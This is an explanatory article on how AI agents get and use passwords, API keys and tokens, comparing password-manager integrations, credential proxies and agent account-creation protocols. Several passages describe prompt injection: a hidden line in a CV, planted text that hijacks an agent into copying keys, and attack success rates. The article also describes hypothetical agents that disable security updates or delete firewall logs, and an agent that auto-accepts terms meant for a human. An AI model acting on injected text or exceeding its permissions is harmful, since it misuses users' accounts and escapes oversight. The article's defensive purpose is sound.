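# Credential access by AI agents: password vaults, API keys and the limits of user consent

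## What is a credential, and how does an AI agent come to have one?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions through software tools, such as opening web pages, editing files, running code or calling an online service. Much of this work requires an account. To pay an invoice, read a team's calendar or publish a website, the agent needs a credential, which is anything a service accepts as proof of who is making a request. Passwords are the most familiar kind, but agents also use one-time codes, browser cookies, API keys and access tokens. The damage from a leak depends a good deal on which kind of credential leaked.

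### Authentication and authorization

When a request arrives, a service decides who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorization). The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as the process by which a caller proves possession and control of something tied to an account. A bank, for example, authenticates a customer at sign-in, then authorizes or refuses each transfer.

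A password check shows only that the caller knows the password. Maria might give an agent her airline login so that it can change one flight. The login doesn't include that instruction, so the airline treats the agent as Maria and authorizes it to do anything she can do, including cancelling her other trips.

### What a thief could do with each credential

NIST divides authentication secrets by how long they stay useful to an attacker. A short-term secret is useful for a limited period, while a long-term secret lets the attacker impersonate the account holder until someone manually resets it.

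| Credential | What a thief could do with it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Sign in as the owner, unless the service also asks for a second proof | Until someone changes it |
| One-time code | Complete one sign-in, usually only together with the password | Seconds or minutes |
| Session cookie | Carry on a session the owner has already opened, with no password or code | Until sign-out or a timeout |
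| API key | Call the service from any program, within whatever the key allows | Often until someone revokes it |
| Access token | Call the service for the purposes in the token's scope, the list of things it may be used for | Until it expires, commonly minutes or hours |

A session is the period in which a service treats a browser or program as signed in. At sign-in, the service gives the browser a secret string, usually in a cookie, and the browser sends it back with each request so that the user doesn't have to type the password again. In most cases, anyone who presents the string gets access. NIST's *Session Management* therefore requires services to end sessions after a fixed total time and after a period of inactivity. It also points to newer designs in which the user's software must prove cryptographically that it holds the secret, which makes a copied string much less useful.

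API keys are made for programs, which cannot read a code off a phone, so a key usually works without a second proof of identity. Keys also tend to stay valid for a long time. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on public code repositories in which many exposed secrets still worked long after their owners had published them by mistake. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81% in a year. GitGuardian sells software that detects such leaks, and a detected key does not necessarily still work.

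Access tokens are narrower by design because a service issues each one for a limited purpose. Services often do this through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without handing over the password. NIST warns that an access token, and the refresh token that an application uses to get new ones, may remain valid long after the user has left. It forbids services to treat a token alone as a sign that the user is present. An agent that works overnight normally uses its tokens while the user is away.

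Credentials also include database logins, the private keys that open remote servers, and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the nine types found in add-ons for agents. Losing a wallet key is especially bad because no issuer can revoke it.

### Where people and companies keep them

A vault is a password manager's encrypted store of a person's or team's logins. A secrets store holds keys and passwords for programs and releases them under set rules, for instance only to the server that handles payments. Both replace scattered copies with one well-guarded place, which then becomes a target. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorized access to secrets belonging to applications on its platform and advised affected users to replace their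 credentials. Kenney and colleagues note that the disclosure does not establish that the intruders took or used every secret.

A cloud console is the website where a customer of a cloud provider manages servers, databases and other people's access. A person signed in to the console with enough rights can create new keys, which can keep working for years after the session ends.

### How an agent reads and acts

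The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text (images too, in many products). Ordinary software around it does the rest. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to update a file. The model works out the steps and outputs a request for a tool that reads the file. The surrounding software runs that tool and adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model then writes the new version and outputs a request for a tool that saves it. Longer tasks repeat this cycle many times, and at each turn the model works from the accumulated text, known as the context.

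A password in the context is therefore text like any other, which the model can repeat in an answer, write into a program or send to an outside service. Copies also build up without the model deciding to make them. Kenney and colleagues list the places where a key pasted into a chat may end up: conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, generated code and error reports. Most of these exist to store and retrieve information, so deleting the original message may leave the key in several of them.

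Programmers often print secrets while debugging, and this habit is riskier in agent software than in conventional programs. Chen and colleagues examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that extend an agent, from a public marketplace and found credential leaks in 520 of them, about 3%. Most of these leaks were due to developers' carelessness, but 83 of the skills were malicious. In the careless group, 73.5% of the faults came from code that printed a secret while running. In a conventional program, the printed secret appears on the developer's screen or in a log. Agent software commonly feeds printed output back into the model's context, where someone can later retrieve the secret by asking a question in plain language.

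### The Model Context Protocol

Developers used to write a separate connection for each pairing of an AI application with a tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that began at Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives them a common format. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares the protocol to a USB-C port. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools, and the agent's application calls them. The announcement of the July 2026 specification includes a simple example of a call, in which the application sends the name of a tool, "search", and a search term, "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

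A server needs a credential to read someone's email, though some searches need no account. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST paper, describes OAuth as MCP's primary method for authorizing agents. Some servers use plain API keys. In *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits found official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab that took their credentials from a configuration file on the user's computer.

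The protocol is now widely used. The Model Context Protocol project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits, but this includes automated systems fetching the same package repeatedly, so it is a poor measure of how many people use the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a more tangible measure, with more than 950 servers in the company's own directory.

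### Prompt injection

An agent reads a great deal of text that its user did not write, and some of it may contain instructions planted to make the agent follow someone else. This is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of an employer that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so.

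Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they don't separate instructions from data. A model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, including both the employer's request and the candidate's hidden line. Database software can keep commands apart from the data they operate on, which is how developers brought SQL injection under control. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should instead limit what a misled model can do.

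Training has made prompt-injection attacks less successful. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own results for its GPT-5.6 models. The largest gap was between direct and hidden attacks. The Sol model failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, while instructions hidden in content that agents processed succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, the most resistant of the three models tested. A few percent is low for a single attempt, but planting text on web pages takes little effort and an attacker can try many times. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the way a con artist manipulates a person.

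When an attack succeeds, the harm depends on the agent's access. The model scoring CVs can at worst recommend the wrong candidate. If it could also send email from the employer's account, an attacker could use the hidden line to make it send one.

### Four ways an agent comes to have access

The most direct way for an agent to get a credential is for someone to give it one. A user pastes a key into the chat, which Trail of Bits describes as a common pattern, or a developer writes one into the agent's standing instructions. Radware's *The New .env* documents a version of this among programmers. Coding agents read a project's instruction file at the start of every session, and some of these files contain working keys. The key enters the agent's context before the user has asked for anything, whether or not the task requires it.

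An agent may also find a secret in files it can read. Software that runs on a person's computer generally runs with that person's rights, and developers' machines tend to hold keys in configuration files and in environment variables, the named settings that an operating system passes to programs. Chen and colleagues point out that many skills inherit this access without anyone approving the use of a particular credential. The way secrets are stored can also expose them to other users. In April 2025 Trail of Bits found that the configuration file of Anthropic's Claude Desktop application on macOS, which could contain API keys in plain text, was open to every user and program on the machine. Even without an attack, an agent looking into why a program cannot reach its database might well open the settings file that contains the database password.

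In a browser, the agent can work in a session where the user is already signed in. It doesn't need the password, because the browser sends the session cookie with each request. The website cannot reliably distinguish the agent's clicks from the owner's. Misuse of the account is a more likely problem here than theft of the credential, because an agent in an open session can send a message or place an order without anyone stealing anything. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users of its Atlas browser to run the agent in logged-out mode when a task, such as researching a holiday, does not require an account.

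Finally, other software can use the secret on the agent's behalf. The agent names the service it wants, and a separate program, called a credential broker, adds the key to the outgoing request. This keeps the key out of the agent's context and most of the places where copies collect. The key still permits the same actions, however. Kenney and colleagues observe that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation that the service has authorized.

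An agent often gets access in several of these ways at once. For example, a coding agent may reach a company's code through a broker and also read a database password in a forgotten file.

### Why an agent is not an ordinary script

Programs used stored credentials long before agents did. A script that copies sales figures into a spreadsheet each night needs a key, and a reviewer can read its code, list every call it makes and issue a key that covers only those calls. No such list exists for an agent asked to find out why last night's copy failed. It may read a log, then a settings file, then query the database or restart a server, choosing each step based on the last result. Kim and colleagues treat this as a basic difference from traditional software, whose workflows developers mostly fix in advance.

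Deciding how much access to grant an agent is difficult in practice. Least privilege, the rule that each party gets only the access its task needs, depends on somebody knowing what the task needs. Booth and colleagues asked industry, as an open question, how to apply the rule to an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment.

An agent can also produce unwanted results through actions it is permitted to take. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible. It switches off security updates because they cause restarts. In another scenario, an agent that installs software patches has permission to write across the whole file system.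 A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. These are illustrations, not reported incidents. In both, the agent stays within its technical permissions and nobody uses a stolen credential.

Kim and colleagues place agents on a scale from workflows that a developer defines in advance to workflows that the model generates during the task. At the fixed end, a reviewer can still list the access needed, much as for a script. At the other end, whoever issues the key has to set its limits before anyone knows which steps the work will take.

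## How can an agent use a stored password or secret without seeing it?

An agent can sign in to a website without knowing the password if other software fills in the form. The agent asks to sign in, the user approves, and a password manager enters the password while the agent is not reading the page, so the password never enters the agent's context. Programs that call an online service directly have no form to fill in, so developers use other methods, such as a proxy that adds the key to each outgoing request.

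### How 1Password signs Claude in to a website

Cohen and Culea (2026) announced a product of this kind in *1Password for Claude* on 16 July. It lets Claude use passwords and one-time codes from a person's 1Password vault while working in Chrome on a Mac. 1Password's security document describes the design in enough detail to follow a sign-in from start to finish. Suppose Maria asks Claude to change her flight, and the airline's website requires her password.

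Maria must first pair the Claude desktop application with the 1Password application. 1Password starts by checking Claude's code signature, which the publisher adds cryptographically and macOS can use to tell who published an application and whether anyone has altered it since. 1Password requires a valid signature, an entry on its own list of trusted partners, and proof that Anthropic's Apple developer team published the application. Maria then confirms the pairing for one 1Password account, and 1Password saves it. Pairing lets Claude request logins but does not release any.

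Each time Claude starts a new task, its application gives 1Password an identifier for that agent session (one run of the agent, not a signed-in session on a website), and 1Password creates cryptographic keys tied to it. Every later request must include proof that the sender holds those keys. If Maria has a second Claude task open, reading restaurant reviews for her trip, that task cannot use the airline login she approved for the first. An instruction hidden in a review might mislead the second task, but that task would have to ask Maria for her approval separately.

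At the airline's sign-in page, Claude asks for a login and can attach a short reason. A model that has read planted text may give a false reason, and 1Password treats every part of the request as untrusted. It uses the request to search for matching logins and displays it as plain text, so the request cannot imitate 1Password's own windows. Maria sees the suggested login and can approve it, choose another, add more or refuse, and 1Password releases no password without her approval. A false but believable reason would still appear in the prompt, and she would have to judge it herself.

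The user's approval lasts for the whole agent session, and a new session needs a new approval. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Claude can move across several sites within one task without asking for the logins again.

1Password's desktop application then sends the approved login to its browser extension on the same Mac. The two verify each other's identity, and the software that carries their messages cannot read or change them. The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk. It deletes the login when Claude signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. The nine-hour limit matters if the signal never comes, for instance because the agent has stalled, but it is longer than a task such as changing a flight should need. 1Password also records each approval in the account's usage history.

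The 1Password extension fills in a login only on a page that matches a website saved with that login. If a malicious page sent Claude to an imitation of the airline's site at a different address, 1Password would not enter the password. On the real site, Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through. The password has left the page by the time Claude resumes reading. If the submission fails, 1Password clears every field it filled before it reports the failure. The pause also depends on Anthropic's software, because Claude's own browser extension reads the page.

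Claude receives only a few pieces of information from 1Password:

- the title of each login that Maria approved
- its username or email address
- the websites saved with it
- whether each request succeeded or failed

1Password compares these details to the suggestions its extension normally shows on a web page. The details do enter Claude's context, as does whatever the airline displays after sign-in.

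An agent that controls a browser could also try to click through 1Password's menus. To prevent this, Agentic Mode removes the 1Password extension's suggestions, save prompts and notifications from the tab the agent controls. The feature is on by default, even for people who never paired 1Password with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*. While Claude is in control, users must close its tabs before they can use the extension to sign in to other websites, according to 1Password's setup guide.

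Agentic Mode protects the vault but not accounts that are already open. If Maria had signed in to her email in the same browser, Claude might be able to use it without going through 1Password. In *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, the developer Flavio Copes recommends a separate browser profile for Claude with no accounts signed in, so that Claude can access them only through 1Password.

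The integration does not support passkeys, which replace the password with a private key on the user's device. Copes explains that the device uses the key only after a person acts in person, such as by touching a fingerprint sensor. An agent can wait for its user to do this but cannot do it alone, so it cannot work unattended on a website that accepts only passkeys.

### The risks that 1Password accepts

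1Password lists four risks that the design does not remove. The most important for users is that its guarantees end once the website accepts the login. After that, what Claude does in the account depends on Anthropic's safeguards. Cohen and Culea give the example of a small business owner who asks Claude for a revenue summary from Stripe, a payments service. The owner approves the sign-in and gets the summary without typing a password or a code. If the same login allows refunds, Claude may also be able to issue them, without any involvement from 1Password.

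A prompt injection during the task would therefore reach Claude while it is signed in to the account. The account's pages may also display secrets that 1Password never handled, such as an API key on a settings page, and Claude can read them. Anthropic tells users that browser-based AI still carries risk and asks them to check which credential each prompt names.

Another risk is an attacker who already controls the Mac. Someone who has administrator rights, or who can run programs as the user, can interfere with the protections. 1Password designed its checks to stop unauthorized software from misusing the integration, but they can't protect a fully compromised computer.

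1Password also has to trust the Claude application after pairing. It has verified who published the application, but it relies on the application to describe its agent sessions accurately. A compromised copy could request logins. 1Password points out that each release of a login would still need the user's approval, in a prompt that names the requesting application. The name would not help Maria much, because it would be correct and she would be expecting requests from Claude.

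The website receives the password, and so does any script running on the sign-in page, just as when a person types it. 1Password reduces exposure by filling in the password only on matching pages and submitting the form immediately, but it cannot control what the site does with the password afterwards.

### From cloud browsers to 1Password for Agents

1Password first built this kind of sign-in for browsers in the cloud. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) announced Secure Agentic Autofill on 8 October 2025 for customers of Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents on its own computers. The user approves a request on their own device, and the password travels through an encrypted channel to a copy of 1Password's extension in the remote browser, so nobody along the way can read it. The password still ends up in a browser on Browserbase's computers,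 whereas 1Password for Claude delivers it to a browser on the user's own Mac.

1Password announced 1Password for Agents on 22 October 2026, which extends the approach to personal agents from several companies (1Password, 2026). Each agent proves its identity to 1Password with a digital key, and the user approves the sign-in on their own device. The announcement listed many partners, but few of the integrations were ready.

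| Integration | Status |
|---|---|
| Browserbase | In early access since 8 October 2025 |
| Claude, through its desktop application and Chrome on a Mac | Available since 16 July 2026, in beta according to Anthropic |
| Muse (Meta) and Grok Bot (SpaceXSI) | Rolling out from 22 October 2026 |
| Claude Duet, ChatGPT Work and dots, Perplexity | Announced, but not available at the October launch |

The announcement described the ChatGPT integration in the present tense, but 1Password's product page offered a waitlist for agents other than Muse and Grok Bot. *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* (McNeal, 2026) also listed ChatGPT, Claude Duet and Perplexity as still to come. An Anthropic executive said in the announcement that 1Password would "soon" complete sign-ins for Claude Duet, an agent that works inside a team's existing tools.

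For Claude on the Mac, every new agent session requires a new approval. On its page for the newer integrations, 1Password says the frequency of approval requests "may vary by integration". It also repeats the warning that, after a sign-in, the agent may be able to see information and take actions in the account, depending on the agent and the website.

### What Bitwarden and Proton do differently

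Bitwarden, another password manager, passes the secret to a program on the user's computer. *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything* introduces its Agent Access SDK, an open-source toolkit for developers. The user pairs an agent with Bitwarden once. When the agent needs a credential, it sends an encrypted request for that one item, and the user approves or denies it in a command-line tool. If the user approves, Bitwarden encrypts the credential, sends it and places it in the running program.

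Bitwarden's toolkit passes the secret to a program and works for any software, including programs that never open a browser. The drawback, Copes notes, is that the secret stays hidden only if the receiving program doesn't pass it on to the model. 1Password avoids this problem by putting the password directly into the web page and clearing it if the submission fails. Bitwarden's toolkit is also much less mature, having come out in March 2026 as an early alpha. Bitwarden advises testers to use sample data and stay away from live systems.

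Bitwarden offers a separate MCP server that lets an AI assistant search and manage a vault. The assistant can retrieve a password through this server, so the password enters the model's context. In *How Bitwarden helps secure Agentic AI access to your credentials*, Babcock (2026) strongly recommends using the server only with a model that runs on the user's own equipment. That keeps the password away from an outside AI company, though the model can still repeat it or put it in the wrong place.

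Proton Pass, a password manager, also lets the agent read passwords, but it limits and records the agent's access instead of hiding them. The user creates an access token, chooses which vaults it opens and sets an expiry time between one hour and one year. After the user pastes instructions into the agent, it can retrieve logins from those vaults without asking for approval each time. In an example from Proton's *agent command*, the agent requests the password for a saved database login and gives "Running nightly backup" as its reason.

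Proton requires a reason of up to 300 characters for each such request and stores it in an encrypted log with the item and the action. The user can see what the agent read only afterwards, and the agent writes the reason itself. If the user deletes the token, the agent loses access to the vault immediately, but any password it has already read keeps working until someone changes it. Proton's *How to use Pass access tokens* warns that anyone who sees the token can open the selected vaults.

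Proton's command-line tool gives agents a viewer role by default, but users can also make an agent an editor or manager of a vault, so Proton's description of this access as read-only does not hold for every configuration. Users can also restrict an agent to a single item, which would suit a nightly backup that needs only one database password.

Proton's approach lets an agent keep working while the user is asleep. 1Password for Claude requires someone to be present to approve logins, and Copes thinks the lack of an overnight mode is deliberate.

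Developers who build their own agents can hide passwords from the model without a password manager. Copes describes how to do this with Browser Use, an open-source library for browser agents. The developer gives each secret a name, such as "x_pass", and the model receives only the name. When the model enters "x_pass" in a form, the library substitutes the real password. The developer can tie each secret to one website and stop the browser from visiting others. A screenshot that shows the password would still put it into the model's context, so the developer needs to guard against that too. The developer's script still holds the password in readable form, so it needs to load the password from a safe place.

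### Secrets for agents that run code

Agents do much of their work outside websites. For example, a coding agent can propose a change to a project on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, by sending a request directly to GitHub's API. The request needs a key. The developer can keep the key in a file, give it to a single program, leave it with a proxy, or arrange for the program to obtain a temporary one. The choice matters most when an attacker has hijacked the agent by planting instructions that it follows.

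| Where the secret is | Who can read it | What a hijacked agent could still do | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a plain file | The agent and most other programs running as the same user | Copy the secret and use it until someone revokes it | Usually nothing about who read the file |
| Injected into one process | That program and the programs it starts | Use the secret through the program, or copy it if the agent controls the program's code or output | The release of the secret, if the vault keeps a log |
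| In a proxy | The proxy and the service that receives the request | Send any request that the proxy's rules allow | Each request, with its destination and outcome |
| Issued on demand for a short time | The program that receives it | Use or copy the secret until it expires, then ask for another | Each time the system issues a secret, and to which program |

Many developers keep keys in a plain-text file named ".env", which offers almost no protection against an agent that runs with the developer's permissions. Techzine reports that .env files and long-lived tokens rarely appear in traditional logs of online services, even though they can give direct access to systems that a company's customers depend on. The service may record each call, but the key is the same whether the developer or a thief made the call.

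#### Injecting a secret into one process

With process injection, the vault's software starts a program and passes it the key as an environment variable, so the developer doesn't have to leave the key in a file. Bitwarden's toolkit does this with its "run" command. The variable disappears when the program ends. Until then, the program can read the key, and on some systems so can other software running under the same user account.

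The protection depends on which program receives the key. A fixed tool that sends the request to GitHub and prints only the result can keep the key from the agent. If the developer starts the agent itself with the key in its environment, the agent can read it. A program that the agent has just written is not much safer, because it may print the key while running. This was the most common fault in the carelessly written skills that Chen and colleagues examined.

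Process injection also leaves the audit log incomplete, because the vault can record when it released a key but not what the program did with it. Bitwarden says its toolkit will make better auditing possible in future, and it plans to include logging in a browser extension.

#### Adding the secret in a proxy

A proxy, a program that relays network requests to a service, can act as a credential broker by adding the secret to an agent's requests. Docker's software runs the agent in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and runs the proxy outside it on the user's computer. According to Docker, the sandbox contains only a placeholder for the key. When the agent sends a request, the proxy looks up the real key and writes it into the authorization header, the field that carries proof of identity, so the service receives an ordinary request with a valid key.

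Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* says that a sandbox normally contains the developer's real keys, which a hijacked agent can read and send out. With Nous Research's own proxy, the attacker would get only tokens that work through that proxy. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, adds the threat of malicious code packages. Agents often install packages written by strangers, but a package cannot steal a key kept outside the sandbox.

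The proxy itself needs protection. Requests to online services are normally encrypted, and Nous Research's proxy has to decrypt them before it can insert the key. An attacker who took over the proxy could therefore read both the requests and the keys.

A hijacked agent can still send requests, and the proxy will add the key to any request its rules allow. Infisical's *Agent Vault*, a product in preview, lets an administrator write narrow rules that limit each service to certain kinds of request, addresses within the service and MCP tools. In the company's example, an agent that investigates faults may use 4 of the 12 tools offered by Linear, a service for tracking work. Its access expires after 30 minutes, and an administrator can revoke it sooner.

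Proxies also keep a better record, because every request passes through them. Infisical's sample log records each request's time, type and destination, the agent's name, and the person it was acting for. It also shows whether the proxy added a credential to the request, let it through without one, or blocked it. An investigator could tell from the log that an agent posted to a company's Slack channel at 14:02, but not whether anybody had asked it to.

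Proxies and vaults can work together. Bitwarden's toolkit connects to OneCLI, an open-source gateway that intercepts an agent's calls to a service and fetches the key from the user's vault. The agent never receives the key, and the developer can replace it in one place.

#### Issuing secrets on demand

A program can also start with no key for the service and obtain one when needed by proving its identity. Copes describes 1Password's Credential Broker, which has been in public preview for business accounts since July 2026. For example, a job that publishes a website presents a signed token that identifies the code repository and branch it comes from. 1Password compares these details with a policy written by an administrator. If they match, it releases the secrets for the job and logs the delivery under the job's identity, without asking a person to approve the release.

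Despite the product's name, the job receives the secret and can read it, so an agent running inside the job may be able to read it too. An ordinary API key may also remain valid after the job ends. Delivering the secret when the job needs it saves the developer from storing a key with the job permanently, but a stolen copy still works until the key expires or someone revokes it.

1Password also describes credentials that are created when a task starts and removed when it ends. A copy should be useless by the next day. A hijacked agent could still do a lot of damage during the task, and the short lifetime offers less protection than it appears to if the task is long or the agent can request another credential.

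Auth0, a company that sells sign-in services, offers on-demand access for agents that work while their users are away. Developers of such agents have often stored a long-lived token for every user, so a single leak could expose all of the users' accounts. With Auth0's product, the agent proves its identity with a private key or certificate and gets access to a user's account when needed. The developer no longer keeps a token database but now depends on Auth0 to guard the users' access. An attacker who steals the agent's private key may also be able to make requests in the agent's name.

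### Protecting the secret and limiting its use

A system can hide a key from an agent and still let the agent do anything the key allows. fnox, a tool for managing developers' secrets, has separate settings for hiding a key and for limiting its use. In an example from fnox's documentation, the agent sees a placeholder instead of its GitHub token. A separate rule lets a proxy use the real token only for requests that read, create or modify things in repositories belonging to one account. A hijacked agent could not use the token to delete a repository, but it could open a misleading discussion or copy private information into a public one.

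An attacker who steals a key can use it from their own computer, even after the agent has finished. If the key stays hidden, the attacker has to act through the agent while it is running, and the developer can end the attack by stopping the agent. Limiting the key's use reduces the harm an attacker can do in the meantime, as well as the harm the agent can do by misunderstanding its task.

A hidden key can be more dangerous than an exposed one if it permits more harmful actions. For example, a company might keep one key in a proxy that has no rule against using it to delete the customer database, and another in a plain file that can only be used to read a list of shop opening hours. Theft of the second key would be embarrassing, but a single mistaken request with the first could stop the business. An administrator with time to fix only one should start with the key in the proxy.

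A proxy's rules apply only to requests that pass through it, so a thief who gets the same key from an old configuration file can bypass them by contacting the service directly. A limit that the service attaches to the key applies to every copy. The safest arrangement uses both, with the service restricting what the key can do and the proxy restricting it further for each task.

Websites rarely let users issue a limited token for a personal account. Copes points out that airlines and banks generally don't, so an agent has to sign in through the same form as its user. 1Password can control which site receives Maria's password and how long the browser extension holds it, but it cannot limit what the password gives access to.

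## How do agents create and rotate API keys?

An agent that can sign in to a service can often create a new credential there. Many services for businesses and software developers let a signed-in customer create an API key on a settings page, and some also let a program create one. The new key never passes through the user's vault, so the vault's time limits and approvals don't apply to it.

### Four routes to a new key

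People have usually replaced API keys by logging in to a web dashboard, clicking "regenerate", copying the new key and pasting it where their software will look for it (Lane, 2026, *Key And Token Rotation Needs An API In An Agentic Age*). An agent in a signed-in browser can follow the same steps. The page displays the new key, so the key enters the agent's context even if a password manager kept the login password out.

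Some services show a new secret only once. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lets customers retrieve the secret part of an access key only when they create it, according to its documentation page *Manage access keys for IAM users*. An agent has to save the key immediately, and saving it in an unencrypted file leaves a readable copy behind.

An agent can also create a key through the cloud provider's API instead of the web page. To do this, it needs an existing credential with permission to create keys. On AWS, a single command creates a key for a named user and returns the secret.

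Developers sometimes give the agent a separate tool for the job. In *What 36 Providers Taught Me About Programmatic API Onboarding*, Lane (2026) describes writing a small script for each service he depends on. He modelled the scripts on one from SoundCloud that opens a browser for the user to authorize the request, then prints the new application's identifier in the terminal.

Firerun's *Vercel Connect Now Mints a Separate Stripe Key for Each Agent* (2026) describes a tool from Vercel, a web hosting company, that creates a key inside the developer's Stripe account with only the permissions the developer picks. Vercel stores the key and the agent's code requests it while running, so the developer never pastes it into a settings file.

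All of these routes require the user to already have an account. If an agent needs a service its user has never joined, it usually has to stop and ask the user to sign up, create a key and paste it into the chat. Several companies have designed protocols to remove this interruption, and the one from Cloudflare and Stripe is the furthest along.

### How the Cloudflare and Stripe protocol works

On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare, which hosts websites and registers domain names, began letting agents open accounts, buy services and obtain API tokens for their users. The agents do this through a protocol that Cloudflare designed with Stripe (Cloudflare, 2026). Developers use it through Stripe Projects, an addition to Stripe's command-line tool.

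Suppose Sam, a developer, asks a coding agent to build a booking website for a hairdresser and publish it at a new address. Sam signs in to Stripe and starts a project. The agent fetches the catalogue, a machine-readable list of the services it can set up, and chooses hosting and a domain name to fit Sam's request. Sam doesn't need to know which companies offer them.

Cloudflare needs to know whose account to use. Sam has already signed in to Stripe, so Stripe confirms his identity to Cloudflare. If no Cloudflare account exists for his email address, Cloudflare creates one immediately. If he already has one, Cloudflare sends him to an OAuth page, where he can grant the tool access to it.

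Cloudflare then returns an API token. Stripe's tool stores the token and makes it available to the agent, which uses it to publish the website.

To pay for the domain, Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token that Cloudflare can charge. The agent never receives Sam's card number. By default, Stripe limits spending to $100 a month for each provider. Stripe warns that providers don't share this limit, so three of them can charge a total of $300 a month.

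#### Which steps need a person

InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four steps that still require a person: signing in to Stripe, accepting the terms of service, setting up billing, and deciding whether to merge the agent's code into the project. Sam would also have to approve the OAuth request if he already had a Cloudflare account.

Sam can do most of this before the agent starts. Stripe suggests signing in, linking provider accounts and adding a payment method in advance, so that browser windows don't interrupt the work. Each link stays authorized until Sam removes it, and he can reuse it for new projects, so an agent working for him months later could create resources at Cloudflare without another OAuth request.

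The tool also has options for automated use that accept confirmation prompts and providers' terms without asking. Cloudflare requires a human to accept its terms, but an agent running the commands could in principle select the option that accepts them.

None of these steps caught a mistake in Cloudflare's own demonstration. According to a viewer quoted by InfoQ, the prompt asked for the domain superseal.club, but the agent bought superseal.cc. Patrick Hughes, a developer also quoted in the article, warns that such purchases "do not unwind". The spending limit would not have prevented the mistake, since the wrong domain can cost as little as the right one.

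#### Where the new credentials go

Stripe's tool keeps encrypted copies of credentials, but by default it also writes them in plain text to the project's .env file. Only Sam's user account can read the file, but coding agents commonly run under that account. Stripe instructs agents never to display the values, though a hijacked agent might ignore that instruction. If Sam later removes a service, its old credentials stay in the file until he deletes them or refreshes the file.

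The protocol does make keys easier to trace. In *E2B sandboxes are now available through Stripe Projects*, Yip describes a developer who creates a key by hand, names it something like "agent-testing-foo-1234" and hopes to remember which agent uses it when something breaks. With Stripe Projects, one command lists the accounts and services that belong to a project. Yip works for E2B, which runs sandboxes for agents and helped design the protocol.

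### Where the protocol and its rivals stand

Stripe Projects is growing but is not yet stable. Cloudflare called it an open beta in April, while Stripe labels it a developer preview in its command reference and warns that commands may change. By November 2026, its documentation listed services from more than 60 providers. Stripe has a commercial reason to expand it. Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents make 70% of the requests for API resources that reach Stripe through its command-line tool.

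Stripe is also testing a Provisioning API, open only to companies admitted to a private preview, which would let other companies' platforms create accounts and credentials for their users. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* sets stricter rules than those for the command-line tool. The platform must get fresh approval from an authorized user each time it creates, changes, rotates or removes a resource. If the price or terms change before the purchase goes through, the platform must show the user the difference and ask again. Coding agents may not call the API directly, whereas in Stripe Projects the agent runs the commands itself.

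In May, InfoQ found nothing comparable at AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which all still required a person to open the account and handle the credentials.

The main rival is auth.md, which WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, released on 21 May 2026. It does not depend on a payments company. A service publishes registration instructions in a text file on its website, and any agent that can read the file can follow them. WorkOS's *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) describes two ways to establish whom the agent works for. If the service trusts the company that runs the agent, that company can sign a statement naming the user, and the service issues a credential immediately. Otherwise, the user has to confirm the registration with a one-time code.

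In WorkOS's own product, the agent gives the user a link. The user opens it, signs in and reads a short code back to the agent, which submits it to complete the registration. A service can also let an agent start anonymously with a few permissions and grant more after a user has claimed the registration. According to WorkOS's *Agent Registration*, each service decides whether agents receive a short-lived access token or a durable API key, so two services that follow the same protocol can issue very different credentials.

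Few services have adopted auth.md. In August, Lumar's *auth.md* described adoption as being in early pilots and named three live services, with no independent count of the rest. Have I Been Pwned, which tells people whether their data has appeared in a breach, also publishes an auth.md file, but its instructions have the agent make an ordinary OAuth request that the user must approve.

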